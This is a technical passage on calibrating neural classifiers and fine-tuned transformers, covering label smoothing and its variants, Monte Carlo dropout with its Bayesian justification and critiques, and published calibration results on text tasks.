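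Smoothing also does little for a model that isn't overconfident to begin with. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, studied large language models during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Predicting each token is then a classification over the whole vocabulary. Smoothing lowered the calibration error on a multiple-choice exam and barely changed accuracy. The gain was clear for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but much smaller for those with 3 billion and 1 billion. They attribute this to small models' internal vectors having few dimensions relative to the size of the vocabulary, which limits how much probability the models can concentrate on one token. A tagger with 768-dimensional vectors and 37 labels is unlikely to face that limit.

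### Temperatures below 1

A smoothed model that is more accurate than its confidence ceiling is underconfident and needs a T below 1. For example, a three-class model might have the target logit gap of 3.33 on every prediction, get 99% of held-out texts right and split its errors evenly between the other two classes. The logit gap that matches this accuracy is ln(0.99/0.005) = 5.29, so T = 3.33/5.29 = 0.63. Scaling cuts the NLL from 0.102 to 0.063.

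In a smoothed model, a fitted T below 1 is not necessarily a warning sign, and forbidding such values as a safeguard would block the correction. The fitted value could also be close to 1. Müller and colleagues found that any change in temperature made their smoothed translation model worse.

### Tighter clusters

Smoothing affects the vectors inside the network as well as its output. Write x for the vector that enters the output layer and wₖ for the row of output weights that belongs to class k, which Müller and colleagues call the class's template. The squared distance between them is

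‖x − wₖ‖² = x·x − 2x·wₖ + wₖ·wₖ

x·x is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, and wₖ·wₖ is usually similar across classes, so a high logit x·wₖ means that x lies close to the template wₖ. Smoothed targets require the same logit gap between the correct class and every wrong class, so training moves x towards the correct class's template and to an equal distance from all the others.

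Müller and colleagues checked this by projecting the vectors of many images onto the plane through the templates of three classes. Each class formed a broad cloud without smoothing, but a tight cluster at one corner of a regular triangle with ε = 0.1. The tight clusters lost information that the broad clouds had held, such as how much a particular poodle resembled a fish.

Distillation, in which a small network (the student) trains on the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher), relies on that information. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

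Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, found similar harm when reusing a network's vectors on a new task. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then fitted only a new output layer for a different set of photographs. Accuracy was 81.4% without smoothing and 74.6% with it. For text, smoothing is a risk for anyone who plans to compress a fine-tuned transformer into a smaller one or reuse its vectors elsewhere.

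### Damage to the ranking

Smoothing can improve ECE while making confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues trained image models from scratch, varying only ε. Smoothing often lowered the error rate on the full test set, but this advantage reversed as the models skipped more of the images they were least confident about. When the required error rate on ImageNet was 1%, the smoothed models could answer almost none of the images.

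They then mixed 40,000 ordinary test photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes. The models had not trained on the drawings. The table gives the error rates among the most confident tenth of the predictions.

| Model | ε | Photographs | Drawings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, 50 layers | 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| | 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| | 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 1.1% | 6.3% |
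| | 0.1 | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| | 0.3 | 3.3% | 20.0% |

This is odd at first sight, because (1 − ε)π + ε/K rises with π, so softening the true probabilities leaves their order unchanged. The order survives only if the model fits all its data equally well, though. The explanation is easiest to see in the loss. Zhou and colleagues show that smoothing adds one term to the ordinary loss:

ε(z_y − z̄)

where z_y is the true class's logit and z̄ is the mean of all the logits. This term lowers the true class's logit whether or not it is the highest. When the model is right, the true class is on top, so smoothing narrows its lead. When the model is wrong, smoothing pushes the true class further below the wrong answer.

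Xia and colleagues calculate that smoothing adds a downward push of ε(1 − 1/K) to the top logit on a correctly classified training example and an upward push of ε/K on a misclassified one. With three classies and ε = 0.1, these are 0.067 and 0.033. Right answers therefore lose confidence relative to wrong ones, and the effect grows in proportion to ε, as the error rates in the table do. As this predicts, the smoothed models had higher top logits on wrong answers than on right ones at equal confidence on test images, while the unsmoothed models showed little difference.

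There is less evidence for text. Xia and colleagues trained a recurrent network on film reviews and again found that smoothing worsened AURC, despite lowering the error rate. But they used ε = 0.6, which sets the two-class target at 0.7, and the network was not a pretrained transformer. The explanation for the harm also depends on examples that the model fits badly in training, whereas a large transformer fits nearly all of its training examples. Determining whether an ε of 0.1 does comparable harm in fine-tuning requires comparing E-AURC for the same model with and without smoothing, case by case.

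### Repairing the ranking

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, propose a correction that needs no retraining. It replaces confidence with a normalised top logit:

s = (z_max − z̄) / (Σₖ |zₖ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The user picks p by trying a few values on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest AURC. On 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, this method was among the best tested. One large network could not get below a 5% error rate however few images it answered, but with a tuned score it reached 2% while answering 55% of them. Xia and colleagues found that normalisation undid most of the harm from smoothing and did almost nothing for unsmoothed models. It helps smoothed models because, among predictions with equal confidence, s falls as the top logit rises, and in these models the predictions with higher top logits are more often wrong.

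These results come mainly from tasks with 1,000 classes, and the formula is much less useful with few classes. With two classes, the centred logits are always m/2 and −m/2 for a margin m. The margin cancels, so every input gets the same score. With three classes, multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the score, so (0.7, 0, 0) and (7, 0, 0) score the same although their confidences are 0.50 and 0.998. For sentiment or yes-or-no tasks, dropping smoothing is better than relying on this repair. The score is not a probability, so it is useful only for ranking.

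Zhou and colleagues instead change the training with MaxSup, which replaces z_y in the extra term with the highest logit, so the penalty always falls on the class the model predicts. On a small vision transformer, accuracy was 74.2% without smoothing, 75.9% with it and 76.1% with MaxSup. Keeping only the part of the smoothing term that acts on logits above the true class cut accuracy to 73.6%, which supports their account of the harm. MaxSup also kept accuracy at 81.0% in the test with a new output layer. These experiments used images and mostly measured accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about ranking in text.

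Xia and colleagues warn that setting ε below zero to reverse the effect makes training unstable. The targets for the wrong classes become negative, so the loss falls without limit as the predicted probabilities of those classes approach zero.

### Spreading the share unevenly

Uniform smoothing assumes that all wrong answers are equally plausible and that all examples need the same amount of smoothing. Several variants drop one of these assumptions and add others.

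Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, set the smoothing strength separately for each example at each training step. They estimate the network's confidence from the length of its internal vector and adjust the strength in either direction to correct overconfidence or underconfidence. The method relies on vector length being a good guide to confidence. In their tests on images, it lowered ECE and maintained accuracy.

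*probly* includes label relaxation, which replaces the single target with a range. Any prediction that gives the wrong classes a total probability of at most 0.1 has zero loss, and the loss for other predictions depends on their distance from that range. The loss therefore doesn't push confidence in the correct class above 0.9, but it also doesn't lower confidence that has already reached 0.95 or 0.999.

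If several people have labelled each example, their votes can set each class's share of the target. Koller, Kauermann and Zhu (2022), in *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification*, had ten experts label each satellite image, so an image with seven votes for one class and three for another got targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Training on these targets gave better accuracy and calibration than training on the majority label. The approach assumes that disagreement reflects real ambiguity rather than carelessness, and it needs many labels per example, which few text datasets have.

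Context-aware smoothing, from Huang, Luo and colleagues, bases the shares on the model's past mistakes. They run an unsmoothed model on a support set, labelled data that resembles the training data, and count which characters it confuses after each preceding character. Characters that the model often gets wrong in a given context get smoothed targets, with the share spread according to the counts, and the rest keep ordinary targets. They then fine-tune the model further on these targets. ECE fell to between 1.2 and 2.2 points on the word readers and to about 7 on the speech systems. Temperature scaling still had the lower ECE on five of the six systems, but the smoothed speech systems also had nearly 2 points higher sentence accuracy.

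The method assumes that the model's errors on the support set predict its later errors, and it needs enough data to count the support-set errors. With the 37 entity labels of OntoNotes, one table per preceding label would have 37 × 37 × 37 = 50,653 cells, most of them empty. The method's advantage for entities is that common, easy labels such as O would usually keep their full target.

Boundary smoothing, from Zhu and Li, is designed for entity recognition models that score whole spans instead of tokens. For every pair of start and end positions, the model gives a probability to each entity type and to "not an entity". Only about 0.93% of the 3.78 million candidate spans in CoNLL-2003 are entities. Boundary smoothing leaves a probability of 1 − ε on the annotated span and spreads ε over the spans within distance D of it, where moving either end by one word counts as one step.

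In "Marie Curie joined the University of Paris in 1906", with ε = 0.1 and D = 1, the span "University of Paris" gets a target of 0.9 for organisation. The four spans one step away, "the University of Paris", "of Paris", "University of" and "University of Paris in", each get 0.025 for organisation and 0.975 for "not an entity". If D is 2, the spans one step away share ε/2, and the spans two steps away share the other ε/2.

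Because the model gives each span a single probability, the ceiling on its confidence is 0.9 however long the name is, without the multiplication that lowers the confidence of token taggers. On CoNLL-2003, ECE over predicted entities fell from 7.2 points to 1.3 at ε = 0.1, and on OntoNotes from 6.3 to 3.4. Ordinary label smoothing, which spreads the share over entity types, did not raise F1 in the same model and sometimes lowered it. Zhu and Li suggest that types such as person and location are too distinct for smoothing between them to help, whereas annotators often disagree about where a name ends.

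Their own test gives little support to the idea that boundary smoothing works by softening annotators' inconsistencies. If it did, it should help more when the training data has more of them, but adding artificial boundary errors did not noticeably increase its benefit. Their other explanation is that ordinary targets may make the model harder to train, because they jump from 1 to 0 between neighbouring spans whose internal vectors are similar. Smoothing also made the models less likely to predict a name. On five of eight datasets precision rose and recall fell slightly, so the method is a poor choice where missing a name is worse than predicting a false one.

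## Averaging predictions with dropout left on

Monte Carlo dropout leaves the training targets and the trained weights alone and changes only how the model runs at test time, when dropout stays on:

1. Run the network M times. In each pass, every dropout layer sets each unit to zero with probability r, the dropout rate, and divides the surviving units by 1 − r to keep their expected values the same.
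2. Apply the softmax to the logits of each pass, which gives a probability pₘₖ for pass m and class k.
3. Average the probabilities over the passes: p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ.
4. Answer with the class that has the highest mean probability, and use that mean as the confidence.

The dropout rate r is usually the one used in training, as in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy study. For BERT, that rate is 0.1.

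Monte Carlo dropout averages probabilities, not logits. If three passes on a two-class task give "positive" probabilities of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.90, the mean is 0.80. Averaging the logit margins and then applying the softmax would give 0.856.

Unlike temperature scaling, averaging predictions this way can change the model's answer, for better or worse. In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) averaged ten passes of T5, a transformer that generates text. Its summaries got slightly worse on two news datasets and clearly worse on Reddit posts, where the score for word overlap with a reference summary fell from 26.1 to 24.3.

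### What averaging can correct

Averaging lowers confidence only where the passes disagree, as they do in the example above. Passes that give confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 average to 0.987. If the model is wrong on one in five such texts, it is overconfident by almost 19 percentage points, and running more passes won't fix that.

The confidence of the averaged prediction can't exceed the average confidence of the single passes, and it is lower when the passes favour different classes. The method therefore suits overconfident models. If label smoothing has already left a model underconfident, averaging will probably make it more so.

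Averaging the passes uses no labels, so the averaged probabilities may not match the model's accuracy. A temperature can correct this. The user runs the M passes on labelled held-out texts, takes the logarithms of the mean probabilities as logits and fits T to them. Fitting T with dropout off and then applying it to the averaged output would correct some of the overconfidence twice.

### Scores from several passes

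Besides averaging the passes, researchers use how much they differ to separate two kinds of uncertainty, which *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) defines. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model best explains the data, and it shrinks as data accumulates. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data itself, which more examples of the same kind can't remove. For example, more data could resolve a model's uncertainty about a review in a dialect missing from its training data, but a review that reads "Well, that was a film" stays ambiguous however many reviews the model has seen.

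The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. The entropy of the mean, H(p̄), is meant to capture both kinds of uncertainty together. The mutual information between the label and the model's weights is meant to capture only the epistemic part:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

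The subtracted term is the average uncertainty within single passes, and the remainder comes from disagreement between passes. The table gives both scores for three sets of passes in a two-class task.

| Passes | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.987 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.001 |
| 0.95, 0.55, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.404 | 0.096 |
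| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same confidence and entropy, and only the mutual information distinguishes them. In the last row, every pass gives an uncertain prediction, as might happen with an ambiguous review.

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) compare three scores in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*. Sampled maximum probability is 1 minus the confidence after averaging. Probability variance is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, averaged over the classes. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is the mutual information. They describe BALD as a measure of total uncertainty and the other two as measures of epistemic uncertainty, but they have BALD and sampled maximum probability the wrong way round. Suppose every pass gives the same probabilities, with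 0.80 for the top class. BALD is then 0 even though the prediction is uncertain, while sampled maximum probability is 0.20 despite the passes agreeing.

The mean probability is the only one of these numbers that can be compared with accuracy, so ECE applies only to it. The others are for ranking predictions. None of them can be used to detect an error that every pass makes with high confidence.

### The Bayesian reading

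The theory behind dropout, which treats the network as an ensemble of thinned networks, is enough to justify averaging predictions over random masks. This averaging became popular as a measure of uncertainty because *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave it a Bayesian justification.

A Bayesian treatment of a network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its weights ω. The training data X, Y turns the prior into a posterior, which favours weights that explain the data. A prediction is then an average over all possible weights:

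p(y | x, X, Y) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

This integral cannot be computed in practice for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω), chosen to have as small a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior as possible. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Gal and Ghahramani take q to be the distribution that dropout produces. Each weight matrix is a learned matrix with some columns randomly set to zero, so each random dropout mask gives a random set of weights from q.

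Finding the best q means minimising

−Σᵢ E_q[ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

If each expectation is estimated from a single random mask, the first term becomes the ordinary dropout training loss. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits q, and the M passes estimate the integral by sampling.

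Gal and Ghahramani tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. As they gradually rotated an image of a 1, the network's answer changed from 1 to 5 to 7. Over 100 passes on the intermediate images, the softmax output for the chosen class was scattered over almost its whole range, although a single pass could have given a value near 1. A text classifier should ideally behave this way on unfamiliar text, but a dropout rate of 0.5 produces far more scatter than BERT's 0.1.

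The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, which a fine-tuned transformer does not have. BERT has hidden dropout and attention dropout, as *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) calls them, but many of its weight matrices receive inputs to which dropout has not been directly applied. The zero-centred prior also fits fine-tuning poorly, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights that developers want to stay close to.

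The prior also rarely reflects what anyone actually believes. For a classifier trained on N examples with weight decay λ, Gal and Ghahramani's formula implies a prior standard deviation of √((1 − r) / (2Nλ)). With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, that is 0.067 for 10,000 examples and 0.021 for 100,000. Developers who keep the same weight decay on a larger dataset unknowingly assume a narrower prior.

### Objections and replies

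Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the dropout distribution doesn't have to narrow as evidence accumulates, as a posterior should. Copying every training example ten times leaves the average loss per example unchanged as a function of the weights. With the same dropout rate and penalty, the best weights and the spread between passes therefore stay the same, whereas ten times as many independent observations would shrink a real posterior. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) found the same in experiments, where the spread depended on the dropout rate and not on the amount of training data. The spread also grew with the size of the network's output, especially with dropout just before the last layer.

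Gal, Hron and Kendall had already proposed learning the dropout rate r during training as a remedy. They replace the on-or-off masks with values that lie mostly near 0 or 1 but vary smoothly, so that gradients can adjust r. The objective includes a term that pulls r towards 0.5, with a strength proportional to 1/N. On synthetic data from a straight line plus noise, the learned rates were near 0.5 with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell as it should. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but point out that it does not guarantee how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference.

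The objection holds for a classifier already fine-tuned at a fixed dropout rate. The spread of its predictions across passes can't show whether it was fine-tuned on 1,000 reviews or 100,000, though it may still show which of two texts the model is less certain about.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a gap in the mathematics that Ghahramani had helped develop. Dropout puts all its probability on separate points in the space of weights, and a Gaussian prior gives any such set of points a probability of zero. The KL divergence between the two is therefore undefined, so the objective doesn't strictly exist. They fix this by blurring the points slightly, or by putting both distributions on a fine grid, and letting the blur or the grid spacing shrink to zero. Once they subtract a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, both methods give the same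 limit, and its gradients match the ones that dropout training already uses. Training therefore stays the same, but the new objective is unreliable for choosing the prior's settings. They suggest that this may be why people have to choose those settings by validation error instead.

The harshest criticism comes from Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), who call the method "essentially non-Bayesian" in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function. Dropout on ten weights allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different models, and none was the true one, so the approximation gave the true model zero probability. The approximation always has many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has one, and the positions of those peaks depend on which weights are zeroed, not on the data. They argue that the method assumes a different model, in which weights switch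 on and off at random, and never updates the switching probabilities from the data.

The zero probability is less serious than it sounds, because any finite set of models will miss the exact truth and a model that is slightly off can still predict well. The criticism about the peaks is more serious, because it means the spread between passes comes partly from the method itself. A 2025 engineering review, *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics*, still lists poor calibration and an overly restrictive posterior among the method's limits.

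None of this shows whether averaging helps a given classifier. Even an accurate approximation of the posterior would be badly calibrated if the model or the prior were wrong, and a crude approximation may still reduce overconfidence. A user has to measure ECE on held-out data either way.

### The order of averaging and multiplying for names

In entity recognition, the confidence in a name is usually the product of its tokens' probabilities. With several passes, the user can average each token's probability and then multiply, or multiply within each pass and then average, and the results can differ. For example, if a name has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 in one pass and 0.5 and 0.5 in another, the first method gives 0.49 and the second gives 0.53.

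- Averaging per token gives 0.7 and 0.7, and the product is 0.49.
- Multiplying per pass gives 0.81 and 0.25, and the mean is 0.53.

The difference of 0.04 is the covariance between the two tokens' probabilities across the passes. It is positive here because both tokens have their lower probability in the same pass. If one pass gave 0.9 and 0.5 and the other gave 0.5 and 0.9, the covariance would be negative, and multiplying within each pass before averaging would give 0.45. The gap widens as the name gets longer. For a five-token name with all tokens at 0.9 in one pass and at 0.5 in the other, averaging first gives 0.17 and multiplying first gives 0.31.

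Multiplying the token probabilities within each pass and then averaging across passes matches the averaged model, because the product rule holds within each pass. Averaging each token's probability across passes first discards the dependence between tokens. The resulting confidence isn't necessarily less accurate, since an overconfident tagger might be better calibrated at 0.49 than at 0.53.

Zablotskaia and colleagues average first, which suits a model that writes one token at a time and needs the averaged probabilities to choose the next. A tagger can average the token probabilities to choose the labels, then compute the product for each predicted name in every stored pass. Without fixed labels, the passes may mark different spans, such as "University of Paris" in one and "Paris" in another, and their products would refer to different names. Vazhentsev and colleagues score a whole sentence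 by adding up its tokens' uncertainty scores, so longer sentences tend to look more uncertain.

Standard dropout also fits the Bayesian interpretation poorly. If a forward pass represents one set of weights, it should drop the same units for every token, but the usual implementation draws a separate mask for each token's vector. This probably weakens the covariance.

### Choosing the passes, the rate and the layers

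The error from using few passes is proportional to 1/√M. If the model's confidence on a text varies across passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 10 passes has a standard error of 0.063, the mean of 20 has 0.045 and the mean of 100 has 0.02. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Vazhentsev and colleagues used 20. Using few passes also biases the mutual information downwards, and a single pass always gives zero. Users can run the passes in parallel as one batch, but this still takes M times the computation.

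The evidence conflicts on how much the dropout rate matters. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's regression tests, networks trained at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended training with almost the same uncertainty. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* calls the rate crucial, and Gal, Hron and Kendall's work assumes the same. Even very low rates can matter. With a rate of only 0.05 or 0.005, Gal and Ghahramani's network predicted house prices with an average error of 2.97, compared with 3.07 without dropout.

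Finding the best dropout rate normally requires retraining the model at each rate tried. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) proposes refitting the rate after training, by minimising NLL on held-out data, for a variant of dropout that multiplies units by Gaussian noise. Like temperature scaling, this fits one number on a few labelled examples, but each rate tried requires new passes through the model, and a rate far from the training one can reduce accuracy.

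Transformers apply dropout after the embedding layer, inside the attention heads and before the output layer. Vazhentsev and colleagues switch it on in all of these places, citing earlier experiments in which ordinary random masks beat the plain softmax at finding errors only in that setting. A rough calculation shows why dropout before the output layer alone adds little. Suppose 768 units contribute equally to a logit margin of 4. At a dropout rate of 0.1, random masks change that margin by a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the confidence stays within about 0.001 of 0.982. Real contributions are uneven and partly cancel, so the true variation is larger, but averaging over many units still limits it.

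### Models trained without dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's argument covers networks trained with dropout, as BERT was. Many newer models don't use it. The default configurations of the Llama decoders and of ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, set the dropout rates to zero. Switching on dropout in such a model does nothing, because all M passes are identical when the rate is zero. The mutual information is then exactly zero for every text, which a careless user could mistake for certainty.

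Raising the dropout rate only at test time adds noise that the weights never adapted to, and the forward passes no longer sample from a distribution that training fitted. Fine-tuning with dropout on is better because it gives the model some chance to adapt, although most of its training happened without dropout.

Developers often fine-tune large decoders with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Dropout then usually acts only on the inputs to those matrices, so the forward passes differ only in what the matrices contribute. It is an open question whether this variation helps calibration, and the minimum check is a comparison with the plain softmax on held-out data.

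### Cheaper and more varied masks

If dropout masks in the output layer alone varied enough, the rest of the transformer would need to run only once per text. *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020) proposes choosing masks that keep dissimilar units active together instead of drawing each unit independently. The method needs no change to training and gave good uncertainty estimates with few passes.

The tool for this is a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution over subsets that favours subsets of dissimilar items. The user records the units' outputs on the training set and computes their correlation matrix C. The probability of keeping exactly the set of units S is

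P(S) = det(C_S) / det(C + I)

where C_S contains only the rows and columns of C for the units in S, and I is the identity matrix. With two units whose correlation is 0.9, the determinant is 1 for keeping neither, 1 for keeping either one alone, and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for keeping both. These add up to 3.19, so the probability of keeping both is 0.06, and each of the other three outcomes has 0.31. If the units were uncorrelated, all four outcomes would have 0.25. Units that carry the same information thus rarely appear together, and different masks rely on different information.

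A DPP on a correlation matrix keeps at most half of the units on average, and fewer when they are correlated. In the example, it keeps an average of 0.75 of the two units. A network trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 keeps about 90% of its units during training, so these masks distort its logits. Vazhentsev and colleagues correct for this by fitting a separate temperature for each mask on held-out data.

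They also make the masks more varied by drawing a pool of 100 and keeping 20 or 50. One version applies a second DPP to the pool to pick masks that differ from one another. The other keeps the masks whose predictions vary most on text from another source, in this case 5,000 film reviews. Only the small classification head runs repeatedly, and the added computation is less than 0.5% of what ordinary Monte Carlo dropout adds. However, the setup is more complicated, because it requires computing correlations, tuning several settings and using a temperature for every mask. All the variation also comes from the head, so if the transformer below it represents a sentence wrongly, every mask works from the same error.

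## Results in text classification

Temperature scaling and label smoothing owe much of their good reputation among people who fine-tune transformers to *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. In that paper, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that temperature scaling worked well on test data from the same source as the training data, and that label smoothing helped on data from other sources. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still cites them for both methods, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction after training, but the detailed results are more mixed.

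### In-domain and out-of-domain tests

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text, on three tasks with five runs each. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data, SNLI, consists of sentences about photographs, and the out-of-domain test, MNLI, covers several genres of speech and writing. In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and the out-of-domain test uses pairs of tweets. In commonsense reasoning, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The training data is SWAG, and the out-of-domain test is HellaSWAG, a harder set that exploits the statistical biases of pretrained models.

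They fitted T on in-domain development data only. For label smoothing, they set ε to 0.1 and spread it over every class except the correct one. The table gives ECE in percentage points, along with the accuracy of the plain model.

| Model | Test data | Accuracy | Plain | Scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed and scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | SNLI | 90.0% | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 8.37 |
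| | Quora | 90.3% | 2.71 | 0.97 | 6.33 | 8.16 |
| | SWAG | 79.4% | 2.49 | 0.85 | 10.01 | 10.89 |
| | MNLI (outside) | 73.5% | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 4.05 |
| | Twitter (outside) | 87.6% | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 5.78 |
| | HellaSWAG (outside) | 34.5% | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 5.34 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 91.2% | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| | Quora | 91.1% | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 8.69 |
| | SWAG | 82.5% | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 11.40 |
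| | MNLI (outside) | 78.8% | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| | Twitter (outside) | 86.7% | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 5.31 |
| | HellaSWAG (outside) | 41.7% | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

The plain models were already close to calibrated in domain, with errors of 1.8 to 2.7 points, far below the 16.5 that Guo and colleagues measured on a deep image network. Pretraining seems to explain part of the difference, since ESIM, an older recurrent network without pretraining, had an ECE of 7.0 on SWAG and 19.6 on HellaSWAG. Temperature scaling then reduced all six in-domain errors to about 1 point, a small absolute improvement in every case.

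Desai and Durrett report that temperature scaling cut BERT's ECE on SWAG from 2.49 to 0.85, with a best T of 0.99. That temperature can't produce so large a drop, because it can change a four-way confidence by only about 0.4 points. The reported T may be an average over runs with temperatures on either side of 1, or it may be an error.

How well temperature scaling works out of domain depends on how far the best temperature is from the in-domain one. Desai and Durrett also found the best T for each out-of-domain test set. For RoBERTa it was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, so the SNLI value was nearly right for MNLI and cut ECE there by more than half. On SWAG it was 1.10 and on HellaSWAG 2.77. A four-way confidence of 0.90, with the rest split evenly, becomes 0.87 at T = 1.10 and 0.52 at T = 2.77, so the in-domain temperature removed almost none of the overconfidence on HellaSWAG. The best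 T was 1.39 on Quora and 2.79 on the tweets. Desai and Durrett suggest that T grows with the size of the shift, which is plausible but doesn't help someone without labels from the new source.

Label smoothing's better calibration on HellaSWAG can be explained by a similar drop in confidence on all data, without any adaptation to the change in dataset. If plain RoBERTa was overconfident throughout SWAG and smoothed RoBERTa underconfident throughout, smoothing lowered mean confidence there by 1.76 + 8.81 = 10.6 points. Subtracting 10.6 from the plain model's overconfidence of 11.9 points on HellaSWAG leaves 1.3, close to the smoothed model's measured error of 2.14. For BERT, the same calculation predicts an error near zero, but the measured error was 5.7, so the drop in confidence is only roughly constant across datasets.

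Label smoothing lowers confidence uniformly, so it should worsen calibration where the plain model was already nearly calibrated. On MNLI, it raised RoBERTa's calibration error from 3.62 to 4.50. Across the six out-of-domain tests, the smoothed model had lower calibration error than the temperature-scaled plain model in three and higher error in the other three. Only its two improvements on HellaSWAG were large.

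### Scaling a smoothed model

Applying temperature scaling to models trained with label smoothing raised their in-domain ECE in all six cases, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. This is strange, because a temperature should be able to undo a uniform loss of confidence, and Desai and Durrett offer no explanation.

On SNLI and Quora, the smoothed target is 0.9 and the models are right about 90% of the time, so an ECE of 6 or 7 points must be mostly underconfidence. Correcting it requires a temperature T below 1. Temperature scaling increased the ECE, so the fitted T was probably above 1. Restricting the search to T ≥ 1 would not explain the increase, because the search would have stopped at 1 and left the ECE unchanged.

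The search may have minimised the smoothed loss rather than the ordinary NLL, which would explain most of the numbers. If a three-class model is right 91.2% of the time and equally confident on every text, the smoothed loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.912 × 0.9 + 0.088 × 0.05 = 0.825, which is 8.7 points below the accuracy. The table compares the errors predicted by this calculation with the reported ones, using the plain models' accuracy to approximate the smoothed models'.

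| Task | BERT, predicted | BERT, reported | RoBERTa, predicted | RoBERTa, reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Quora | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| SWAG | 7.3 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

The prediction is close on SNLI and Quora but more than 3 points too low on SWAG, so the wrong loss can't fully explain the SWAG result. This explanation remains a guess. The mistake is still easy to make, since a training script with smoothing switched on will often reuse its loss function when fitting T. If ECE on the held-out data rises after the fit, the loss function is the first thing to check.

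### Comparisons of several tools

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 120 pipelines that differed in pretrained model, model size, training loss and calibration tool. They used five transformers, each in a base and a large version, and ran six seeds. They trained on IMDb film reviews for sentiment analysis, MNLI for language inference and SWAG for commonsense reasoning. The out-of-domain test sets were Yelp restaurant reviews, SNLI and HellaSWAG, respectively.

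They tested four methods on these models. Temperature scaling set T using in-domain validation data. Monte Carlo dropout averaged ten passes at each model's default dropout rate. An ensemble averaged the probabilities of five separately fine-tuned copies. Last-layer variational inference replaced the weights of the output layer with probability distributions and averaged 50 samples. Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout and then the ensemble, while last-layer variational inference raised it.

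Xiao and colleagues recommend temperature scaling partly because it doesn't change the predicted labels and takes far less computation than Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. They argue that variational inference fails because a variational output layer cannot capture uncertainty well when it is added only at the fine-tuning stage.

They also found that Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference made fewer mistakes on HellaSWAG but gave sharper probabilities, which usually led to overconfidence and a higher ECE. Averaging the dropout passes can't raise confidence, so the individual passes must have been more confident than the network without dropout.

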